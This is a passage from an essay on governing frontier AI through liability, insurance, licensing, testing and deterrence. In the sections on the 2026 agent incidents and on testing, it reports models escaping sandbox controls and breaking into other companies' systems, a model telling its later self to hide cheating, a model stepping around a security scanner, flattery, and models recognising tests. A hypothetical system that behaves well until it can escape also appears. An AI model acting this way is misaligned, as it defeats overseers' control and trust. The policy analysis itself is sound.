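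### Charging for near misses

No plausible amount of insurance would cover the worst disasters. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes collecting damages for them in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. In an example from Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. Weil regards the case as a near miss, because a system that would deceive people for a drug trial might have done something far worse.

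Ordinary damages would cover only the participants' injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the catastrophic risk the developer took when it trained and released the system. He would also have courts treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this conceivable but note that courts are reluctant to add to the list of such activities.

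Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

*S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)*

Here *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. *C_P* is the plaintiff's compensable harm, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. *E_P* measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. *E_P* is 1 if measures that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E_A* is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms.

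Weil's example assumes a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At the $13 million per life that the US Department of Transportation uses, eight billion deaths would come to $104 quadrillion, so *N* is $104 billion. Suppose the trial did $50 million of compensable harm in total and one participant suffered $1 million of it, or 2 percent. If the injury is of average relevance to the larger risk, the participant would receive about $2.1 billion in punitive damages on top of the $1 million.

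The formula creates an incentive to take precautions against extinction. A measure that makes extinction less likely lowers *N*, and therefore the punitive damages, even if it prevents no ordinary accidents.

But the calculation above uses the harm that actually happened as *C_T*, as Weil suggests juries should, although he defines *C_T* as *expected* harm. If the developer pays $104 billion only when an accident exposes the problem, and such an accident had a one-in-ten chance of happening, then its expected payment at the time of release was $10.4 billion. To raise the expected payment to $104 billion, courts would have to award ten times that, or about $1 trillion.

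Weil's rule of thumb implies the larger sum. He writes that if there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable harm. Each warning shot would then have to cost the developer a thousandth of the catastrophe's harm.

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Payment for each if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion | Payment for each if it would be human extinction |
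|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 trillion | $10 quadrillion |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | $104 trillion |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $1 trillion |

A large developer could pay $10 billion, so the proposal might work for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 if warning shots are fairly common. For extinction, warning shots would have to be about 100,000 times as common as the catastrophe. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to prevent the most extreme risks if there are only ten warning shots per catastrophe, and that governments may then need to approve models in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

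Some catastrophes may happen without any smaller incident to warn of them. Weil notes that a more capable system than the one in the drug trial might behave well until it detected a chance to escape human control. Punitive damages would do least to prevent harm from such systems, which worry many researchers most. Punitive damages are better suited to dangers that appear early, such as an agent that breaks into other computers during a test.

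Estimating *N* would be hard for a jury. Weil suggests using tests of the model to estimate the probability that it could cause a given disaster, and the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying these probabilities by the harm and adding the results for each type of disaster would give a lower limit for *N*. Jurors would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew or should have known at the time, ignoring the accident itself. If one expert put the chance of extinction at one in a million and another at one in ten million, their estimates would lead to awards that differ by a factor of ten.

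American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of much more than nine times ordinary damages would be constitutional. The award to the trial participant is about 2,000 times that participant's ordinary damages.

### What nuclear power has to teach

American law has dealt with a similar problem since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because private companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors without a limit on their liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of the Act for frontier AI.

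Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of a nuclear plant bear all liability for harm to the public, even if a supplier was at fault, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the sums that make up the total for one accident.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
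|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The plant's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared premiums | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Harm above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The law also limits the shared premiums to $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims of a very large accident would wait more than six years for the full amount. The second layer has never paid out. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, reports in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers about $71 million.

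Private premiums averaged about $1.5 million per site in 2025, too little to change much about how a company runs a nuclear plant. Trout attributes more influence to inspection and shared risk. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of this liability insurance and sends engineers to inspect plants. The plants' owners also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which conducts inspections and spreads good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the two most senior executives lost their jobs.

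Trout wants a similar law for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Insurers would need to pool their money to offer so much cover, and the government would handle risks nobody could insure. The premium would also correct a form of winner's curse, in which the companies that race ahead are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger.

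Trout thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care. That depends on how much each further dollar of safety spending achieves. On the curve used earlier for the trillion-dollar firm, a developer would spend $1 billion a year on safety if its liability were capped at $200 billion, and $3.5 billion without the cap. Trout also says the cap should be well above what developers could pay. A $200 billion cap would not meet that condition today, because the largest developers are worth far more and the cap would protect them from claims they could afford.

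Weil objects to all liability caps. He argues that Price-Anderson makes sense only as a way to compensate victims and does little to prevent disasters. Its limits may be too low even for compensation. The Congressional Research Service compares them with the harm from the Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation and harm to the public exceeded $90 billion. A similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

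Trout calls the nuclear regime a success, and its safety record is good. But nobody can tell how much of that record is due to insurance, because the plants also need a licence from a government agency that can shut them down. The precedent therefore better supports using insurance alongside strict rules than using it to replace them.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

Trout returned to the question in December 2025 with *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which compares two effects of insurance. Insurance makes clients less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can also make clients more careful by inspecting them, pricing their risks individually or refusing to cover them. Insurance reduces harm only if the second effect is larger.

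The paper concludes that insurance has the most potential against catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the company's customers. Bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish a company for a faulty product by buying from someone else. The paper finds several other reasons AI companies may be too careless, including a race for market share, overconfident founders, and the benefit rivals get from safety research they didn't pay for.

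The evidence it gathers is mixed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, paid for research and lobbied for stricter laws. Others have charged too little to win customers, or helped clients hide information that might be useful in a lawsuit. These are case histories, so they show that insurance sometimes reduces harm but give little idea of how often.

Trout argues that the law should require a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly, instead of imposing a broad insurance requirement on AI companies. Trout would also forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that would probably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though according to the paper the company did not fund the research.

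Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect much less, because of insurers' experience covering cyberattacks. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little idea how often they happened or what they cost. Attackers also kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020, and many doubled or tripled their premiums.

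Insurers also struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, partly because clients disliked more intrusive checks and could go to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on the client's revenue or industry, and better security earned little or no discount. Insurers didn't learn much from their own claims either, because the lawyers they sent to manage an incident often preferred not to document the findings.

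Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. A victim may never learn that an attacker used an AI model, experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a flaw in one popular model could hurt thousands of insured companies at once. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to measure. For the rest, they would start with laws requiring companies to report incidents.

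The single insurer that Trout prefers would solve part of this problem, because developers required to buy cover from it couldn't avoid an intrusive inspection by switching insurers. But a monopoly insurer would still have no data on disasters that have never happened. Trout answers that insurers would model how an accident might unfold, as nuclear insurers do. Nuclear insurers, however, can draw on reactor physics, which is much better understood than the inner workings of a frontier model. In 1957, when they too lacked loss data, they were together willing to offer only $60 million of cover, and the government promised the next $500 million.

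Insurers have so far mostly withdrawn from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April 2026 report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Several start-ups are trying to fill the gap, but if Congress required $500 billion of cover now, probably no one would sell it. The requirement would then amount to a ban unless the government provided the insurance itself.

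### How much to ask of the courts

Van der Merwe and colleagues give liability an "important, albeit subsidiary" role, and would choose regulation if they could have only one. They point out that some harms are too large to pay for, that a case can take years or even decades, and that most cases end in a settlement that creates no precedent. A developer may also avoid looking for dangers in its own models, because a written record of a danger could help prove negligence. They suggest that a law could require developers to investigate, or make them strictly liable for some risks, so that ignorance would no longer help them.

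They still see good reasons to keep liability once regulation exists. Courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, which adds to the cost of breaking it. Courts don't normally treat obeying a rule as a complete defence, so a developer has a reason to do more than the minimum. Many courts in different states are also harder for an industry to influence than one agency.

Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He agrees that liability gives companies too little reason to fund safety research that everyone can use, can't deal with harms such as election interference, and has little effect on governments. The disagreement is largely about how well regulators could write the rules. Weil argues that nobody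 yet knows which precautions would make a powerful model safe, so a developer could follow every rule and still cause a disaster.

Dean Ball, who also argued for regulating companies instead of models, would reduce developers' liability, the opposite of Weil's approach. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that developers who volunteer for private oversight be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. A government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards, and a developer could choose one to audit it every year. The developer would lose its protection if it failed to comply, and the protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

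To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke the licence of a regulator that neglected its duties. Every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong, so developers would have a reason to avoid regulators known to be careless.

Ball accepts that a developer should pay if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people. But he compares AI with electricity and the telephone, and someone who loses money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also thinks people would often sue the richest company involved. Manus, a Chinese AI agent, ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic, and he expects that anyone it harmed would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, however little Anthropic was to blame. Only about half of the money defendants pay in such cases reaches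 the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

Ball's plan would put independent auditors inside frontier companies before any harm occurred, and private bodies might update their standards faster than a government agency. But it would also shield developers who meet those standards from most lawsuits over misuse, so a victim who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud could usually sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find. Van der Merwe and colleagues also warn that protecting developers who meet a standard reduces their reason to exceed it, which matters because the standards are still immature.

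Developers also have little reason to accept the offer if victims can rarely prove that a model contributed to their loss. Strengthening liability, as Weil wants, would make Ball's protection from lawsuits more valuable, so the two proposals could work together better than the disagreement between Weil and Ball suggests. The commission's threat to revoke a private regulator's licence would be weakest if most of the leading developers chose the same regulator, because revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

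## Whether regulators can know enough before harm occurs

Regulators who write a preventive rule must forecast harm, while a court can usually wait for the facts. Weil criticizes such forecasting on the grounds that nobody yet knows which precautions would make a powerful model safe. Supporters of early control reply that the facts about some harms emerge too late to act on. Economists have studied this conflict for half a century, starting with the question of whether to dam wild valleys.

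### What waiting is worth

This work began with two 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Both argue that someone who will know more later should count the loss of that later choice against any step that can't be undone. If a company floods a valley for a dam, it gains nothing from learning afterwards that the valley was worth more dry. Waiting can therefore be right even when going ahead looks beneficial on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value. Henry showed that a planner who ignores it and replaces an uncertain future with its average will take irreversible steps too often.

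Suppose a new AI system would bring society $100 billion of benefits in each of two years if it is safe. It has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause a disaster with a net cost of $1.5 trillion. Releasing it now is worth $30 billion on average (90 percent of $200 billion, minus 10 percent of $1.5 trillion). But if research during the first year will show whether the system is dangerous, waiting is worth $90 billion on average (90 percent of $100 billion), because society would then release the system only if it is safe.

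Waiting also means permanently losing the first year of a safe system's benefits, some of which might have been treatments for people who died in the meantime. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above 6.25 percent.

The answer changes again if only use can reveal the danger, because regulators would learn nothing by waiting. After a year, with one year of benefits left, releasing the system would lose $60 billion on average, so society would never release it. A small trial may be better than either full release or waiting, depending on how the harm grows.

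| First-year decision, if only use reveals the danger | Harm grows with the number of users | Any use risks the full harm |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Trial with 5 percent of users | $87 billion | −$55.5 billion |
| Wait | $0 | $0 |

If having fewer users reduces both the benefits and the harm, a trial costs only $3 billion on average and gives society the information it needs for the second year. But Sastry and colleagues worry that one person could use a model once to design a pathogen. In that case, the trial would bring the full risk and only a twentieth of the benefit. People who want licences are mostly thinking about this kind of harm, whereas those who want to learn from experience are mostly thinking about harm that grows with use.

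### Approval followed by review

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, modelled a case in which only use reveals the harm. A regulator first decides whether to allow an activity. If the activity goes ahead, everyone learns its true value to society per period, *θ*, which may be negative. The regulator can then end the activity at a cost of *k*, or let it continue for a second period that counts *n* times as much as the first. It ends the activity only if continuing would cost more than stopping, which means only if *θ* is below *−k/n*. The expected value of approving the activity at the start is therefore

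*W = E[θ] + n × P(θ ≥ −k/n) × E[θ | θ ≥ −k/n] − k × P(θ < −k/n)*

The first term is the average effect while the regulator is learning, the second is the later value of activities it allows to continue, and the third is the cost of ending the others.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the regulator should block the activity at the start only if its expected effect is negative and undoing it would cost more than some threshold. A regulator should therefore sometimes approve an activity it expects to be harmful. Suppose the activity is equally likely to bring society $40 billion a period or to cost it $60 billion, for an average loss of $10 billion, and *n* is 3. Then *W* is $50 billion minus half of *k*, so the regulator should approve if undoing the activity would cost less than $100 billion.

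The regulator becomes more lenient as uncertainty grows, because it can let a good outcome continue and cut a bad one short. If the possible outcomes were a gain of $140 billion and a loss of $160 billion, the average would be the same but the threshold would rise to $400 billion. This is roughly the opposite of what the precautionary principle recommends.

The result holds only if withdrawing permission can still limit the harm. Withdrawal achieves very little after an engineered pandemic has begun. The cost of undoing an approval, *k*, also depends on how a developer releases its AI system. A company that runs the system on its own servers can switch it off, so *k* may be small. Once the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A regulator who followed the model might therefore allow the company to run a system on its own servers but refuse to let it publish the weights.

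Ottaviani and Wickelgren's leading example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The European Commission approved it in 2014, partly because it thought the two services would be hard to combine technically. Facebook later combined much of the two services anyway, and the Commission fined it for supplying inaccurate information. The US Federal Trade Commission also allowed the purchase, then sued six years later and lost in November 2025. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that integrating the services made a break-up more expensive. In their model, a firm that can choose this cost, *k*, sets it higher than is best for society.

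An AI developer could do the same by building its model into hospitals and payment systems. A model can also become harder to withdraw without the developer planning it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, customers objected so strongly that the company restored it for subscribers within days.

The threat of later review can also keep firms from starting. In the first example, suppose the firm would earn $10 billion a period and would have to pay $90 billion to undo the activity. It expects to lose $20 billion, so it stays out, even though approval followed by review would be worth $5 billion to society. A promise to pay the firm $40 billion if the regulator orders it to stop would bring its expected loss to zero. Ottaviani and Wickelgren discuss such compensation and a promise never to review activities that are beneficial on average.

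Both remedies look unwise for frontier AI. The basic model assumes that the firm can't affect how harmful the activity is and knows no more than the regulator beforehand. But an AI developer greatly affects the danger, so paying it for every AI model that officials withdraw would reward carelessness. The basic model also leaves out liability, which would be the developer's main reason to take care.

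Review can also improve a firm's conduct. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest that WhatsApp may have limited message forwarding partly to gain goodwill with policymakers. But regulators reverse fewer approvals when firms stay out, behave better or make reversal difficult, so a low rate of reversals is poor evidence that the original approvals were sound.

### Slow adoption and required tests

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to be disastrous, and sectors that adopt it may be unable to stop using it. Society becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be proportional to the technology's productivity,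 faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because more could be lost before society learns whether it is safe.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage. Taxing every sector at the same rate helps but generally isn't enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman differ from Ottaviani and Wickelgren mainly in assuming, in their basic model, that information arrives over time no matter how few sectors use the technology. That assumption fits what regulators learn from research on how AI models work and from watching other countries. It fits less well if people can discover a system's faults only by using it. The model is also difficult to apply to AI because the technology changes every few months. Years of safe use of one AI system are only weak evidence about the safety of a much more capable successor.

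Testing lets regulators learn about an algorithm's risks without a full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) models developers who choose among algorithms with highly uncertain side effects. In the model, neither an approval requirement nor compulsory testing is enough on its own to produce the best outcome. But if tests are cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Testing catches the algorithms that would do the most damage, so developers are more likely to be able to pay for the harm that remains, and liability discourages them from building reckless algorithms.

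The key assumption is that tests can reveal the risk of a rare disaster. If they catch only common faults, the developer could still cause more harm than it can pay for, and liability would still give it too little reason to prevent that harm.

Such tests would take place after training and before deployment, the middle period that Gillis and colleagues describe. Their lending model is easy to test because the sample applications resemble the ones it will later receive. Nobody has a comparable sample of everything an AI agent might do during months of work with access to a company's computers.

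### The agent incidents of 2026

An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on whether small failures come early enough to act on. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached a limited amount of private data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test would show the full risk, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

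In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in as a reason to slow down, along with early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

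On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about another two hours. An automatic shutdown that should have ended it sooner failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). In a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

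OpenAI says the pause that followed lasted from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision on the wider halt to September 25, so it seems to have come a few days after the breach. The company also abandoned the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models try to break out so that it can find gaps first. A summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's terms, OpenAI has lowered *k*, at least for copies that it runs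 itself.

These events gave usable warning. OpenAI slowed down and repaired its controls before anyone suffered serious harm, and by September its monitoring could detect a breach within minutes. People who favour learning from experience expect this kind of outcome.

But the July warning was itself a break-in at another company, and the tighter controls that followed failed in a different way ten weeks later. OpenAI could fix each gap after a model found it but could not predict the next one. No government regulator stopped either run, so the episode shows that a developer can act on such warnings when it chooses to, but not that an outside agency would have known enough to make it act.

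An agency that relied on public information would have known very little. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in mid-September the company disclosed six further cases of misbehaviour, the earliest from the previous October. OpenAI published them voluntarily, and has since set itself deadlines of 6 or 12 business days for the simpler cases. In one case, a model left instructions for its later self to hide that it had cheated. People can learn from small failures only if they can see them, and a model that gets better at hiding them would give less warning as it became more dangerous.

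Fried and Sabin also report that many security experts think basic precautions could have prevented a lot of these incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen partly agreed, blaming both weak controls and model abilities that had grown faster than the company expected. If the experts are right, the case for modest early rules is stronger, because a regulator can require a developer to isolate its training runs properly without predicting a catastrophe or even knowing what a model can do.

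### How well tests predict behaviour

Tests before release have a mixed record. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI's standard tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. Review after release worked well in this case because the harm was mostly mild and the company could undo the change in a few days.

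A later case involved an OpenAI model that could work on its own for long periods. While employees were using it, the model took a series of steps to get around a security scanner, and each step looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal use of the model. Its existing tests had missed this behaviour, so it built new ones from incidents like this, which should catch similar behaviour in future.

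Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that this was making pre-release tests less reliable, since a model might behave better when it recognises one. OpenAI now replays records of employees' real programming work to see how a new model would have handled it, according to 日本時事新聞. These replays should be harder for a model to recognise as tests.

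Tests are better at showing that a model *can* do something dangerous than at showing that it can't or won't. If a model breaks into a practice network, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, the testers may just have prompted it badly or given it too little time. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra. That is enough for a cautious company to act on, but it might not be enough for a regulator who has to justify a ban in court.

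Tests should not be expected to catch everything. Medicines go through years of trials before approval, yet *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found that 71 of the 222 new drugs approved in the United States from 2001 to 2010 later had a safety problem serious enough for an official warning or a withdrawal, typically about four years after approval. Only three of the drugs were withdrawn. Few people conclude that the trials were pointless, but nobody relies on them alone.

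OpenAI seems to accept that AI testing is well behind this standard. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It also concedes that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

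### How well people forecast AI

Forecasts of AI's abilities have often been too low. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, spent months estimating the chances of disasters and advances. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Test results can also go out of date quickly. When a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath appeared in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of its problems. A month later, OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for o3.

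This record can be used to argue for either approach. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, a government that waits for clear signs of danger will tend to act too late. But a regulator who wrote detailed rules in 2024 would have relied on the same poor forecasts. Curl and Rozenshtein describe progress as uneven as well as fast. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which was suddenly good at mathematics, a subject critics had long called a weakness of language models. Progress has surprised developers too, as Chen admitted, but they see what an unreleased model can do before anyone else. This early knowledge is the usual argument for liability, but it supports requiring developers to tell a regulator what they know just as well.

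Forecasting harm is much harder than forecasting ability. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 12 percent. The break-even point in the two-year example, 6.25 percent, falls between these estimates. Although the tournament and the example concerned different questions, the gap shows how two well-informed groups could look at the same decision and reach opposite answers.

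Months of argument hardly changed either group's views, and the record on AI progress doesn't settle which group to believe. The specialists underestimated AI's performance at the mathematics Olympiad by less, but that doesn't show that their forecasts of how many people AI will kill are more accurate.

### Wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing

A regulator can block a model that would have been harmless, or allow one that does serious harm. Better tests reduce both errors. With any given test, though, a regulator who sets a stricter threshold to block more harmful models will also block more harmless ones.

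Suppose 1 model in 100 is dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. A regulator who blocked every flagged model would be wrong 11 times for each time it was right. Blocking them all would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That seems likely when the danger is a pandemic, but not when it is rude answers to customers.

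The harm from approving a dangerous product is also easier to see than the harm from delaying a useful one. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration became famous for refusing to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children, most of them in countries that had allowed it. But nobody can identify the patients who died because a useful drug arrived late. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the stricter American drug law passed after thalidomide had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused. Officials get much more blame for harm they allow than for benefits they delay, so a licensing agency will probably lean towards refusal.

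Developers lean the other way, at least where liability is weak.

How long an error lasts matters as much as how often it happens. If a safe system is worth $100 billion a year, an 11-day pause like OpenAI's costs about $3 billion. With a possible loss of $1.5 trillion, that pause would be worthwhile even if the chance of danger were only about 0.2 percent, provided it was long enough to find the danger. OpenAI's pause was long enough to close one gap and check for others, which is a smaller job than showing that a model is safe. A ban lasting years is justified only if the danger is much more probable, and it is likely to stay in force after the evidence for it is out of date unless the law makes it expire.

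When evidence is uncertain, a short delay for testing is much easier to defend than an open-ended refusal. The case for delay weakens if rivals use the time to catch up, or if testers have no clear idea what to look for.

### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

Some of what regulators need to know before harm occurs can be measured. Before each release, developers could record how often they expect a model to deceive users or exceed its permissions, and then publish how often it did. After a few dozen releases, regulators would know whether tests are reliable enough to base licensing decisions on. Incident reports filed under fixed rules would show whether small failures usually come before larger ones. Regular drills could show how long it takes to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

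For accidents of ordinary size, such records might answer much of this question within a few years. If the tests predicted well, licences would be easier to justify. If they predicted badly but models proved easy to withdraw, approving quickly and watching closely would make more sense.

For catastrophes, a safe record is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 50 similar models are released without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster, and by then the models would no longer be similar.

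## Whether penalties can deter national-security threats

Better forecasts of harm do little to help a government that cannot punish the people responsible. This is the usual difficulty in national security, where those people often work for a foreign state or live under its protection.

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment company, and took Urenco's centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because nobody had properly served the summons. Even a long prison sentence would have come too late, because Pakistan already had the designs. Khan's network went on to sell the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The harm fell on whole countries, which could not realistically put a value on it.

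Legislators can't fine a foreign army for buying a machine, so they require the seller to get permission first and punish a seller who doesn't. The government may also know things about the buyer that the seller doesn't, such as that an apparently ordinary trading company is a front for a weapons programme. Shavell's argument for waiting until harm occurs assumes that the firm knows more about the danger than the state does, but in these cases the state often knows more.

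A licensing requirement still depends on penalties for evading it. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union about $17 million of machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. It needed a licence to export the tools, and got them out of Japan by misdescribing them. Some American estimates put the cost of regaining the lost advantage in the billions of dollars, although analysts disputed how much the machines had mattered. A Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences. Penalties that small did not deter companies willing to lie about their exports.

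### Retaliation between states

States also deter one another without courts. A government that threatens to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons relies on an ex post penalty. The threat avoids the judgment-proof problem because the attacker stands to lose its cities, not just limited assets. No nuclear power has used nuclear weapons against another, but there is no way to test how much of this was due to deterrence.

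Retaliation requires the victim to know who attacked. In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, a scientist at an Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could bring charges. The threat of retaliation also deters only attackers who have something to lose. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, even though Japan had the death penalty and later executed 13 of them. Nor can the threat of retaliation prevent accidents that the people responsible don't foresee.

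In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, applied deterrence to AI. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. Expecting this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

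MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. Rivals would sabotage a state's project after the state crossed a line but before a disaster, much as a hotel can be fined for lacking sprinklers before there is a fire. They would therefore have to judge how dangerous the project was before it had done any harm.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism is that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to superintelligence. A nuclear explosion is obvious, but a training run that is close to superintelligence may look just like one that isn't. A state that missed the signs would act too late, and one that misread them might bomb a harmless project and start a war. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what the models trained there can do. DeepSeek's R1 surprised many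 Western observers even though the company was publishing its research.

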